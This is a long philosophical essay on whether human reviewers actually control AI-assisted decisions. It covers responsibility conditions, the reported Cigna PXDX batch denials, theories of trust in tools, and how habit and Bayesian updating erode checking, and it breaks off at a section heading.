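Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what the available interventions would lead to. This condition covers a case that guidance control handles badly. Suppose the officer reads files carefully, but the office has scanned one letter so poorly that nobody could read it. His way of working generally responds to reasons, so guidance control seems to make him responsible for the wrong refusal. Sterz and colleagues can say he was not responsible, because he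 lacked the knowledge this decision needed.

Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Having to act quickly does not remove it, so on this account someone who hits a stop button in a split second to save a colleague has made a real decision.

A person with fitting intentions wants to do the job properly. A racist who supervises a university's admissions software could have the other three and use them to disadvantage applicants of colour. More ordinary conflicts matter too. An HR manager who is supposed to correct unfairness in a hiring tool may also be under orders to invite only the candidates who look best. A benefits officer has a similar conflict if his office judges him on how many claims he closes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight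 of AI* (2025) recommends making the work stimulating and satisfying, but accepts that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility, so effective oversight consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This fits the officer who sees the letter and goes home. He is responsible for the refusal, but he is useless as a safeguard because he lacks fitting intentions.

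The conditions probably affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a system and a drone crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. These are self-reports, and a person can feel uninformed even when she has all the information. Still, an officer who believes his overrides have no effect has little reason to look for letters.

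### Three reviewers with the same record

Suppose the office in the example gives the same 20 applications to three reviewers, Ruth, Karim and Joan. The tool gets one application in 20 wrong on average, but a little over a third of batches this size contain no errors, and this is one of them. Ruth reads every file, compares it with the rules and agrees with the tool. Karim never opens a file; he answers his email and presses "confirm" every three minutes. Joan looks at each screen and would open the file if something alarmed her, but nothing does. After an hour, the log shows 20 correct confirmations for each reviewer.

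If the warehouse worker's application replaced the twelfth, Ruth would open the dismissal letter and grant the benefit. Karim would refuse it, and so would Joan, who would see "income above limit", as she has on several other screens that morning.

Ruth's result depends on how she reads. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who see a system's output first tend to notice information that agrees with it. She might see the recommendation, find the salary in the register and pass over the letter. If she would do that with every file, her hour of reading protects applicants no better than Karim's hour of email, even though she means well and works hard.

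Karim lacks epistemic access, but his decisions still depend on many of the relevant facts because the tool's recommendations do. If the register had shown no salary, the tool would have recommended a grant and he would have confirmed that instead. To find out what he contributes himself, one has to change the facts of the case while keeping the recommendation the same. When the recommendation stays at "refuse", he refuses whatever is in the file.

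Joan is harder to place because she has some control, but only over obvious mistakes. If the tool had recommended refusal for income and the screen had shown an income of zero, she would have stopped and looked. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that AI systems seldom give such clear signs of error. A damaged shovel feels wrong in the hand, and a radiologist can see when a patient breathes during a scan and pause it. An AI system's confidence score is a poor substitute for these signs, since small changes to the input can produce wildly wrong outputs with high confidence. Without a signal, people tend to carry on intuitively when they ought to stop and question the tool. Joan's method might be good enough with a tool that marked old wage entries in red, so her control depends partly on how other people design the tool.

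### A supervisor who would reverse any override

Suppose that Ruth's supervisor wants a particular application refused and will reverse the result if Ruth grants it. Ruth, who does not know this, reads the file, correctly finds that the applicant's income is too high, and confirms the refusal, so the supervisor never has to intervene.

The case follows the pattern of examples the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969, in which someone stands ready to intervene if the agent is about to choose differently, but the agent makes the choice that person wants without any intervention. Many people judge that the agent is responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. Fischer explains this by distinguishing guidance control from regulative control, which is genuine access to alternatives. In his view, responsibility requires only guidance control. Ruth could not have got this application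 granted, but she refused it for good reasons, based on her own reading of the file.

A common objection is that some alternative always remains, and Fischer reports that William Rowe and R. Jay Wallace accused him of simply declaring the remaining ones too slight to matter. He replies by imagining an agent who is not responsible because he has no alternatives, then adding the possibility that the agent might blush involuntarily, which would trigger the intervention. It is hard to see how the possible blush could make him responsible. Fischer concedes that this rests on intuition, not strict proof. Ruth's alternative is more substantial than a blush, since she could deliberately press "change", though the outcome would stay the same. That makes it even easier to call her responsible for what she decided.

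Meaningful human involvement requires both the power to change the outcome and a decision that depends on the case. Ruth doesn't have that power. If she pressed "change" for an applicant who qualifies, the supervisor would refuse the applicant anyway, so her button is a pseudo-option. Fischer locates the value of responsible action in a kind of self-expression, like writing a sentence in the story of one's life, rather than in making a difference to the world. But an applicant with no income needs Ruth's decision to make a difference. Karim has the opposite problem. The office would accept his overrides, but he never makes any, so his decision doesn't depend on the case.

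### Bulk denials at Cigna

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, denied certain claims. Cigna had a list, known as PXDX, of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular diagnoses. Software picked out claims that did not match the list, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..." According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

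One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. At the average pace of about 1.2 seconds per claim, that would take about 40 hours. Spending one minute on each claim would have taken her about 2,000 hours.

If the report is accurate, these doctors were in Karim's position. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records, so a doctor free to remove a claim from the batch would not have known which one to remove. Cigna also gave them little encouragement to find out, since it sent them a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases.

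Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician, because it considered the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor seems to have considered the case and still reached the wrong answer, which can happen to anyone with real control over a decision. According to ProPublica's account, however, the first denial would have gone out whatever the file contained.

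Yet PXDX may have been under meaningful human control at the level of the company. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed it, told ProPublica that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each denial by hand would be inefficient. If so, the system tracked the insurer's reasons, and Muney understood how it worked. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that people still have to argue about which reasons are relevant. The law provides an answer here, because many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with the state's rules.

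Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said PXDX was a way to pay for routine screenings faster and never denied anyone care, because the reviews take place after treatment. In court, it argued that the lawsuits following the report were based on a misunderstanding of how the process works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PXDX is an "algorithm". But a doctor who signs a batch without seeing the files has no more control if a simple list, rather than an algorithm, sorted the claims.

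In the main lawsuit, which began in July 2023, patients accuse Cigna of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report*, 2025). In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed their claims for the unpaid benefits, with permission to amend them, but let some of the patients pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. He rejected Cigna's argument that its discretion allowed it to use an algorithm to decide what was medically necessary, because the health plans required a "medical director" to do so (Mondaq, *Federal court refuses to dismiss challenge*). He ruled only on whether the complaint could go ahead and did not decide what the doctors had done. Proof may be difficult, because insurers in some suits of this kind deny that an algorithm handled the claims, as Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health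 Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports. On 30 October 2026, the patients asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

### Are the conditions too demanding?

One objection is that patients don't always have reason to complain when no doctor has real control over a decision. Before Cigna added a certain nerve test to the PXDX list, for example, it paid for that test every time without looking at the patient's file.

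Decisions that people make without software often fall short too. A tired officer may skim the form, apply a rule of thumb and miss the letter. If control requires knowledge, attention, good intentions and a process that responds to reasons, much of ordinary administration never had it, and it seems unfair to demand it only where there is an AI system. Such control is also expensive. Former Cigna executives told ProPublica that processing a denial the usual way, through a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests on the list.

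The usual reply is that the conditions come in degrees. Sterz and colleagues call someone effective when she is effective enough for her context. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly expect a healthcare robot to respond more to a user's distress than a robot in a shop would. An office can reasonably ask less of a reviewer who approves bus passes than of one who can stop a person's income.

This reply is right, but Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much effectiveness is enough, and an office could use that to call any review sufficient. It could not defend Karim that way, because he has no control at all. He also differs from the tired officer who works without software, because he can issue a complete and plausible decision without taking in any fact about the applicant. The tired officer has to take something from the form to reach an answer, unless his office has a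 default such as paying everyone.

In the illustrative office, we can measure a reviewer's degree of control by how many of the tool's 50 errors they would correct. Karim would correct none. If 10 of the errors looked odd on the screen, Joan would correct about 10, while Ruth might correct 40. But this number is not enough by itself, because someone who overrode every recommendation would correct all 50 errors and get the other 950 decisions wrong. Nozick's pair of conditionals rules out that person, because they would grant the benefit to people who do not qualify.

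### A working definition

A reviewer has real control over a decision if, had the case warranted another outcome, this reviewer would probably have reached it.

The comparison has to hold the tool's recommendation fixed, because otherwise Karim would pass just because the tool is good. The reviewer must also reach the other outcome because of the facts in the case that warrant it, which excludes people who override at random. Finally, the outcome must take effect, so Ruth has no real control over the application her supervisor is watching, even though she is responsible for her own decision on it.

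"This reviewer" means the person as they actually worked on this file. If the officer read application 300 carefully but had stopped reading by application 640, he had control over the first decision but not the second. Whether someone who approves out of habit can still respond to reasons is a separate question. "Probably" allows for degrees, and the required probability should be higher when the applicant has more to lose.

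An officer can fail this test through no fault of his own. If the office had never put the dismissal letter in the file and he had no other sign that the register was out of date, even the most careful reader would probably have refused the warehouse worker. Responsibility would then lie with whoever decided what the file should contain. But her letter was two clicks away, so his control depends on whether, working as he was that day, he would normally have opened a letter like hers. One wrong refusal does not prove that he lacked control, because even Ruth would miss some errors.

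## What it means to trust a decision tool

The officer's attitude to the tool partly determines whether he would normally have opened a letter like the warehouse worker's. If he takes its recommendations as settled, he has little reason to look in the file. Most people would say he trusts the tool, but many philosophers would say he merely relies on it, because nobody can trust software. The disagreement matters for oversight because, on one account of trust, an officer who trusts the tool completely cannot also be checking it.

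### Betrayal and disappointment

In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates Baier's distinction with a lecturer who notices that someone walks past his door every day at five to twelve and starts using this as his signal to leave for class. If the person stays at home one day, the lecturer may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. The lecturer could feel betrayed, however, if the person had promised to knock and then forgot. Baier treats this possibility of betrayal as the sign of trust.

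Annette Baier thought that people who trust someone count on that person's goodwill. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional, and later writers looked for an alternative to goodwill. Karen Jones came to hold that a trustworthy person treats the fact that others are counting on her as a reason to do what they expect. Katherine Hawley considers commitment crucial. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch. Someone who eats the leftovers relies on him but does not trust him, because he never committed to feeding anyone. If the two regularly eat together and have talked about what he will bring tomorrow, he has arguably made a commitment, and he lets the other person down if he brings nothing.

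A benefits tool has no goodwill towards the officer, does not treat his reliance as a reason for anything, and has made no commitment, so on all these accounts he can rely on it but not trust it. Jones wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". This allows for trust in an artificial agent, but a program that turns a wage record into a score hardly qualifies as one.

The accounts fit the applicant's relation to the officer much better. He committed himself to considering her claim when he took the job, and she counts on him to do so. If she learns that he never opened her file, she can feel betrayed, even if the refusal was correct.

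### An attitude of not questioning

Nguyen accepts that these philosophers describe one form of trust, but he argues that there is another, which people can also have towards objects. When he walks along a pavement, he thinks about other things. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, he examines the ground before each step. He relies on the ground in both places, since he has to put his weight somewhere, but he trusts only the pavement.

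He noticed the same attitude towards people after another driver lost control and hit his car head-on. His opinion of the average driver did not change, and he relied on other drivers as much as before, but he could no longer stop worrying about them. So he had lost a settled state of mind, distinct from both belief and reliance, that he had not known he was in until it ended.

On Nguyen's definition, people trust a thing to perform if they have an attitude of not questioning that it will. The attitude combines a disposition to accept immediately that the thing will perform with a disposition to deflect questions about that acceptance. He models this on Richard Holton's account of resolutions, in which a person intends to do something and also intends not to let anything sway her from it. He is confident that the attitude exists but less sure of these details.

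An officer who trusts the tool in this sense accepts its recommendation without weighing the evidence or asking whether the recommendation is right. He may still ask if something striking happens, but he needs a stronger reason than would normally count against a belief. Like Joan, he would probably stop at an obvious contradiction on the screen. But if it occurred to him that employers sometimes report late, he would let the thought pass, even though it bears on the case.

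Trust of this kind is useful because nobody has the attention to question everything. Nguyen compares it to an ordinary plan. Once he has decided where to have dinner, he does not reconsider because of a small change in what he feels like eating, though he would if the restaurant caught fire. An experienced climber can concentrate on the climb because she does not think about the rope, while a novice keeps testing it and telling herself that it will hold. One training method is to practise falling until it becomes boring, so repetition may do more than any decision to produce this trust. An officer in the benefits office who did not have to think about the tool could use the time to telephone applicants.

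Trust also turns an external thing into a working part of the person who trusts it. People normally reason from their memories without checking them first. Nguyen treats the shopping list he shares with his spouse in the same way. He buys whatever is on it without asking who added each item or whether they made a mistake. He uses this idea to explain why people feel betrayed when something they trust fails. A collapsing bookshelf is annoying, but people react much more sharply when their memory or their car's steering fails, because they had made these things part of how they act.

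Anyone who can alter a trusting shopper's list can alter what he buys. If the supplier updates the benefits tool overnight, an officer who trusts it will decide some cases differently the next morning without having changed his mind about anything. Nguyen thinks trust brings this vulnerability along with its efficiency, since both result from removing checks. He describes a new kind of gullible person, who builds each new technology into her thinking before considering what she is letting in.

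### Trust in the makers

One way to avoid talk of trusting objects is to say that people who trust a bridge really trust those who built and maintain it. The officer would then be trusting the analyst and the supplier. An advantage of this view is that makers can have goodwill and commitments, and people can complain to them.

Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, replies with the example of starting a car. He assumes that a person can trust something to perform in a certain way only if she, or someone she cares about, could rely on it to do so. A driver who turns the key relies on the ignition to fire. The manufacturer's employees do not fire it, so she does not rely on them to fire it and cannot be trusting them to. Similarly, nobody at the supplier recommended refusing the warehouse worker.

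A defender could answer that the driver also relies on the employees to have built a working ignition, and that this explains her confidence well enough. Nguyen's example of an old climbing rope is harder to answer. The climber may think highly of the manufacturer and still have to decide whether to trust this rope after years of use. A benefits tool can age too, for instance if employers start sending their wage data later than they used to. The officer can think well of the supplier and still not know whether that has happened.

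Nickel's own account begins with the anger people feel when a car won't start. If they had only predicted that it would start, they should be puzzled rather than angry when it doesn't. He concludes that they also feel entitled to its performance. Someone who bets on heads has no reason to be angry with the coin for landing on tails, but irritation makes sense if a vending machine fails to recognise the same coin, because the coin is supposed to work there. This sense of entitlement need not mean that anyone owes the person anything.

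The officer trusts the tool, in Nickel's sense, if he thinks it is worth relying on and believes it is supposed to get the applicant's income right. He can hold both beliefs and still open every file, so this kind of trust does not hinder oversight.

### Trust before evidence

In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) objects to defining trust as reliance plus something else. She trusts her daughter to boil water for pasta when asked, but does not feel betrayed if her daughter forgets. Coliva takes trust to be a basic stance of unquestioning reliance. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, she argues that this stance comes before the ability to form justified beliefs. Children can learn a language and ways of finding things out only by accepting what adults tell them, and they need both before they can ask whether those adults were reliable.

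Coliva's view is close to Nguyen's, but they classify some cases differently. In Nguyen's terms, someone who has to drive a car she knows is faulty relies on it without trusting it. Coliva would say that the driver neither trusts the car nor relies on it, and is merely using it at her own risk.

It is fair to blame the officer for starting with trust in the tool, even if a child has to start with trust, because the officer already knows how to check a claim without the tool. He has to take some things for granted, such as his own eyesight and the meaning of the word "dismissed", but that is no reason to take the tool's recommendation for granted as well.

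Coliva also accepts that trust should not be the starting point when a lot is at stake. Parents who hire a babysitter for a one-year-old may reasonably start out neutral, check her references, and trust her once they are satisfied. An office that tests a tool before launch does something similar. But a test in the illustrative office would have shown that the tool gets one application in 20 wrong. Parents who learned that a babysitter made a serious mistake on one evening in 20 would keep asking questions about her.

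### Whether to use the word

People also disagree about whether to speak of trusting software at all. Critics worry that talk of "trustworthy AI" encourages people to credit a program with goodwill or responsibility and to forget the company that sells it. The risk is real, especially where there is already an officer to blame. But ruling out trust in a tool also rules out distrust, so staff could say only that they do not rely on it. It is more useful for a manager to hear that an officer distrusts the tool, because that means it is failing at a job it ought to do.

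Nguyen seems right to care more about the attitude than about its name. Even if Jones is correct that software is the wrong kind of thing to trust, an officer can still rely on it without question, and he will miss the same letters.

### Distrust and the absence of trust

Hawley pointed out that people either rely on something or do not, whereas they can trust, distrust, or do neither. On her account, distrusting someone means believing that they have a commitment but not relying on them to meet it. If they never made a commitment, neither trust nor distrust applies. Nguyen draws the same distinctions using the ground he walks on. He trusts pavements and distrusts icy ground, which he questions at every step. He is neutral towards an average hiking path. He may walk for a while without checking, but a bumpy patch is enough to make him look.

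An officer who distrusts the tool in this sense questions each recommendation, including those he follows, so his distrust may not show in how often he overrides it. An officer who rejects recommendations without reading the file does not distrust the tool in this sense, because he is not questioning them either.

A neutral attitude leaves a reviewer free to respond to problems he notices, but it doesn't make him look for them. Nothing in the warehouse worker's case prompts the officer to look, because her screen looks like hundreds of others. To find the letter, he has to question the recommendation on his own initiative, or follow a routine that has him open every file.

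### The argument that trust and oversight conflict

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To oversee the tool, a reviewer has to question its recommendations.
2. To trust the tool is to have a disposition not to question them.
3. So a reviewer who fully trusts the tool does not oversee it.

The premises do not fully support the conclusion, because someone disposed not to question a tool may still question it occasionally, and Nguyen says that trust can survive such interruptions. It follows only that the reviewer does not oversee the tool when nothing overcomes this disposition. That is still a serious problem, because these cases include errors that look like ordinary, correct recommendations.

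The first premise is too strong. DWP's employees examine requests for advances without questioning the model, since they do not know that it is involved. Ruth, who reads every file, may never wonder how reliable the tool is, but she keeps an open mind about whether each applicant qualifies. So oversight requires only that a reviewer treat the applicant's eligibility as an open question. For a reviewer who has already seen the word "refuse", this is nearly the same as questioning the tool, because she cannot treat the question as open while accepting the recommendation as its answer. The corrected premise still conflicts with trust as Nguyen defines it.

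But perhaps Ruth could trust the tool fully and still read every file because her manager requires it. Baier called trust a "fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who supposedly trusts a driver to go straight home but secretly follows in another car. That person no longer seems to trust the driver. Ruth, however, may have no doubts and simply be following a rule. She wouldn't expect to find anything, but she would still see the dismissal letter, which is strong enough evidence to overcome her trust.

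A compulsory routine can therefore replace some of the questioning that trust suppresses, but it helps less when the evidence is weak. Suppose the file contained no letter, only a bank statement with no salary payment in the last month. A reviewer who kept the question open would telephone the applicant, while one who trusted the tool would be more likely to assume the salary went into another account.

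Other precautions do not affect trust because they do not involve checking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts following a teenager who has borrowed the car with buying extra insurance before handing over the keys. The insurance limits the cost of an accident but does not prevent one. Similarly, the office can offer a right of appeal with back pay while trusting the tool completely, so an appeal cannot replace a review before the letter goes out.

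Whether the second premise is true depends on what trust is. Jones and Hawley would reject it, because on their accounts nobody trusts a tool. It is also false on Nickel's account. It is true on Nguyen's and Coliva's accounts, and that is enough to create a problem, because the argument applies to anyone who has the unquestioning attitude, whether or not we call it trust.

An office may find it hard to tell who has that attitude. Asking people is not much help, since reported trust predicted behaviour poorly in Spillner and colleagues' experiment. Nguyen's accident suggests one possible reason. He did not know how much he had been trusting other drivers until he stopped trusting them, so he could not have reported it accurately on a questionnaire the day before.

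### Whether a reviewer can trust and still check

One reply is that trust comes in degrees, so a reviewer could trust the tool moderately. On Nguyen's account, this means the reviewer would need less reason to question it. He would then be in Joan's position, able to catch only the errors that show on the screen. Moderate trust could instead mean checking some of the files. In the illustrative office, an officer who opened one file in five at random would see only about 10 of the 50 cases in which the tool is wrong. This would give him some oversight of the tool, but it wouldn't help applicants whose files he didn't open.

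A second reply is that a reviewer can trust the tool in general and question it in a particular case. But people easily do the reverse, as Nguyen's example of a memory researcher called Esi shows. Esi studies how memory fails and accepts that her own is fallible, but she never doubts what she remembers having for breakfast. Similarly, an officer can attend the training, explain that one recommendation in 20 is wrong, and still accept every recommendation he sees.

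People can also make exceptions to their trust. Nguyen might trust a friend about films and still, for a good reason, doubt what the friend says about the cast of one of them. But the officer has to question recommendations before he has any particular reason to. If he does so every time, he no longer has a disposition not to question the tool, only a well-founded belief that it is usually right. That belief is compatible with oversight, so the reply works only if "trust" means the belief instead of the disposition.

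A better kind of trust is limited to certain functions, as people trust a doctor to practise medicine but not to play jazz. The officer could trust the tool to add up an applicant's income and compare it with the limit, but always ask whether the wage record is up to date. This would save him some effort and still lead him to the warehouse worker's letter. It works only if someone can trace the tool's errors to particular data, because otherwise the office could not tell the officer what to question.

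Alternatively, one person may trust the tool while another checks it. Nguyen refers to Charles Perrow's distinction between organisations whose units question what they receive and those whose units act on it without question. The second kind are efficient, but errors spread through them quickly, which Perrow used to explain disasters such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A checker can stop an error from spreading if she sees the case before the letter goes out and does not trust the officer in turn. If she assumes he has read the file and he assumes she will catch any mistakes, neither of them checks the case.

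Even when the arrangement works, it does not refute the argument, because the oversight comes from the colleague, in the cases she looks at, and not from the trusting officer.

### Leaving the weighing to the tool

The philosopher Arnon Keren's view suggests a defence of trust, which has so far looked like a failing in a reviewer. He holds that trusting gives a person a reason not to weigh certain evidence herself. For example, a patient who trusts a radiologist would have a reason not to set her amateur impression of the scan against the radiologist's. Her impression would probably make the conclusion worse, so she isn't being lazy by leaving it out.

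A reviewer can be in that position with some kinds of evidence. The illustrative officer's wrong overrides cancelled out the errors he corrected. If those overrides all came from his sense of how honest people sounded on the telephone, he would do better to ignore that sense. His reason would be his own poor record at judging voices, and he could act on it without trusting the tool about anything else.

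Nguyen describes accepting something on trust as deferring to deliberation that took place elsewhere. A patient who defers to a radiologist, for example, relies on someone who has studied the scan. The officer cannot defer in this way about the dismissal letter, because the tool based its refusal on the wage register and the letter played no part in the result. If he doesn't weigh the letter, nobody else will before the refusal goes out.

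The officer is also taking a risk with someone else's income. A climber who stops thinking about her rope climbs better, and she is the one who falls if it breaks. When the officer stops questioning the tool, he has an easier morning, but the warehouse worker loses the money if the tool is wrong. She might accept that risk if the office asked her, but he cannot accept it for her, because the office put him there to look at the evidence on her behalf.

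## How repeated use turns checking into habit

An officer who read the file for application 300 but had stopped reading files by application 640 may never have decided to stop. Each time he confirmed a recommendation and noticed nothing go wrong, he may have given the next one slightly less thought. Philosophers and psychologists call the result a habit, a learned disposition to respond to a familiar cue without deliberating.

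### Custom and expectation

In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, a chapter published in 1748, Hume asked why people draw a conclusion from a thousand cases that they could not draw from one, when all the cases are alike. Someone who had seen only one object move after being struck could not infer that every other object would do the same. Reasoning does not seem to explain the difference, because reasoning about one circle leads to the same conclusions as surveying every circle in the universe. Hume's answer was custom, by which he meant that repeating an act or a thought produces a tendency to repeat it "without being impelled by any reasoning or process of the understanding".

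One correct recommendation gives the benefits officer little to go on. After 300, he sees "refuse" and expects the applicant not to qualify, much as someone who sees a flame expects heat. He does this without going back over the 300 cases and drawing a conclusion. Hume thought such an expectation would survive even if the person became convinced that reasoning had no part in it. He also held that belief is a feeling of firmness that people cannot summon or dismiss at will. If Hume was right, the officer can't keep an open mind just by trying, even when a trainer tells him to, but he can still choose to read the applicant's file.

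Hume called custom "the great guide of human life" because without it people would know nothing beyond what they currently saw or remembered. The officer could not do his job if he had to work out again each morning that a payslip usually comes from an employer.

### Duller feeling, easier action

While Hume mainly explained what people expect, the French philosopher Félix Ravaisson, in his essay *Of Habit* (1838), was more interested in how repetition changes what they feel and do. Piazza (2025), in *Rethinking the Double Law of Habit with Maine de Biran*, credits him with the phrase "double law of habit", which means that repetition weakens sensation but makes action stronger, quicker and easier. *Obscure Activity*, a book chapter on Ravaisson, illustrates the first effect with a person getting used to a sound or a climate, and the second with a person learning a motor skill. Conscious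 awareness declines in both cases.

Ravaisson applied the law to moral life too. In a passage that appears in Lyceum Institute's *Ravaisson on the Formation of Second Nature* (2023), he writes that repetition gradually extinguishes pleasure and pain in feeling while making moral activity "easier and more assured". An officer who refuses someone an income for the first time may feel uneasy enough to go back to the file. By the three-hundredth refusal, the unease that prompted him to check has faded, and confirming without checking has become easier.

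The same law can work in the applicant's favour. Ruth, the reviewer who reads every file, probably feels no more about the three-hundredth refusal than he does. But she has opened the file each time, so opening it has become easy and she no longer needs the unease to make her do it.

William James explained habit physically in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He thought that nervous tissue is plastic, so each use of a pathway makes the next use easier, and that practised movements need less conscious attention. The sensation of finishing one step in a practised sequence sets off the next. James mentions absent-minded people who went to their bedroom to dress for dinner but undressed and got into bed, because undressing there usually led to bed. An officer who opens a case, glances at the recommendation and moves the pointer towards "confirm" could click it in the same way, with each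 step setting off the next.

In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), John Dewey described habit as an acquired predisposition to "ways or modes of response, not to particular acts", and objected to equating it with mechanical repetition. For example, an officer could have a habit of looking for the date on every wage record, which would lead him to confirm one case and telephone the employer in another. Repetition alone therefore does not lead to rubber-stamping, and much depends on what the officer repeats during his first weeks with the tool.

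### A cue, a response and a reward

The psychologists Wendy Wood and David Neal argued in 2007 that people form a habit by repeating a response in the same context until the context alone triggers it. The context can be a place, another person or the previous step in a sequence. Rewards help build the habit, but once it exists, the person no longer needs to have the original goal in mind.

In the officer's work, the cue is a screen with the same layout every time, the response is a click on "confirm", and the reward is a shorter queue. He gets the reward immediately, whether or not the decision was right. If he opens the file instead, he usually finds that the tool was right, and the only immediate result is less time for the rest of the queue. He is therefore rewarded far more regularly for confirming than for checking.

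In an experiment published in 2010, Phillippa Lally and colleagues studied how long a habit takes to form. They asked 96 volunteers to choose something to eat, drink or do once a day after a fixed cue, such as breakfast, and to report for 12 weeks how automatic it felt. Typically, automaticity rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Among people whose reports fitted this curve well, the median time to nearly reach the plateau was 66 days, but individual estimates ranged from 18 to 254 days. Estimates longer than 84 days are projections, because the study ended then.

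An office can't count on having 66 days before approval becomes a habit. The volunteers wanted their habits and practised them once a day, whereas an officer may click "confirm" a hundred times a day, which could make the habit form much faster. But applications vary more than breakfasts do, which could slow it down. Lally also found that missing a single day had little effect on how a habit developed, and this may matter more to a manager. If approvals work the same way, one careful morning after a training course will not undo months of routine approvals.

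### Three changes that can look the same

An officer who approves faster and checks less may have learned that the tool is reliable, formed a habit of approving, or become habituated to its warnings. More than one of these changes may have happened at once.

A reviewer who has learned that the tool is reliable holds a belief that new evidence can change. Once approving becomes a habit, seeing the screen prompts the reviewer to click, and this can happen even if the reviewer doesn't think well of the tool.

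Habituation, by contrast, affects what the officer notices. Suppose that every screen carries a yellow warning that wage data may be two months old. He reads it on the first morning, but a month later he no longer notices it. *Algorithmic Habituation* (2026), a theoretical paper on how people adapt to AI systems, gives the classical definition of habituation as a progressive decrease in response to repeated, non-threatening stimuli. It also cites research in which repeated stimuli captured less attention. The opposite process, sensitisation, makes a person respond more strongly. An officer who once ignored the warning and had to explain himself to a tribunal might notice it for months afterwards.

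| | Learning that the tool is reliable | Approval habit | Habituation to warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The officer's estimate of how often the tool is right | The link between the screen and the click | The attention a warning attracts |
| What builds it up | Outcomes he sees, or thinks he has seen | Confirming many times on the same screen | Seeing the warning many times without consequence |
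| What would probably disrupt it | Evidence of errors | A changed screen or order of steps | A warning that looks new or appears rarely |

A thought experiment helps to separate them. Suppose the supplier emails the office to say that the tool has been wrong in one case in five since last night's update. An officer who had only learned that the tool was reliable would revise his estimate and start opening files. One with a strong approval habit might believe the email but still confirm the next ten cases before noticing what he was doing. One who had habituated to the yellow line might respond sensibly to the email because it is new, but continue to overlook the line.

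The distinction matters for fixing the problem. A report of last month's errors corrects a belief about the tool, but it may do little to change the behavior of an officer who already knows about the errors and clicks anyway. Moving the buttons may interrupt his click without changing his opinion of the tool. The processes also reinforce one another. An officer who believes the tool is nearly always right has a reason to check less, and each unchecked approval gives him more practice at clicking. The unquestioning attitude that Nguyen calls trust could develop from any of these processes.

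### A formula for learning from outcomes

Of the three processes, learning is the easiest to describe mathematically. Suppose a person has seen a tool succeed s times and fail f times. A common model gives that person's trust as

trust = (a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

where a and b encode the person's attitude before the first case. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) interprets them as the number of successes and failures the person expects in advance. "Trust" here means an estimate of reliability between 0 and 1. It is a belief and not a disposition to stop asking questions.

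The formula comes from Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. The person starts with a curve showing how plausible each level of reliability seems, which the model represents as a Beta distribution with shape parameters a and b. Bayes' rule updates this curve with the observed results, giving another Beta distribution with s added to a and f added to b. The formula gives the average of this new distribution.

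Suppose an optimistic officer in the illustrative office starts with a = 8 and b = 2, as if he had already seen the tool get eight cases out of ten right, so his trust is 80 per cent. A sceptical colleague starts with a = 2 and b = 8, so his trust is 20 per cent. If both learn the true result of every case, then after 100 cases with five errors, the optimist's trust is 103/110, or 93.6 per cent, and the sceptic's is 97/110, or 88.2 per cent. After all 1,000 cases, their trust is 94.9 and 94.3 per cent, so their starting attitudes make almost no difference.

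Experience also makes trust harder to change. If the tool's first recommendation is wrong, the optimist's trust drops from 80 to 73 per cent. An error after 1,000 cases lowers it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This is reasonable as long as the tool stays the same. But suppose an update makes the tool wrong in 20 of the next 100 cases. The optimist weighs every case equally, so the long good record outweighs the recent decline. Even if he sees every error, his trust falls only from 94.9 to 93.5 per cent, although the tool is now only 80 per cent reliable.

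The formula shows how a thousand cases can support a conclusion that one case cannot, which puzzled Hume, but it assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Hume would presumably say that people assume this only out of custom. The assumption can fail in an office where the supplier can change the tool overnight.

### How trust carries over

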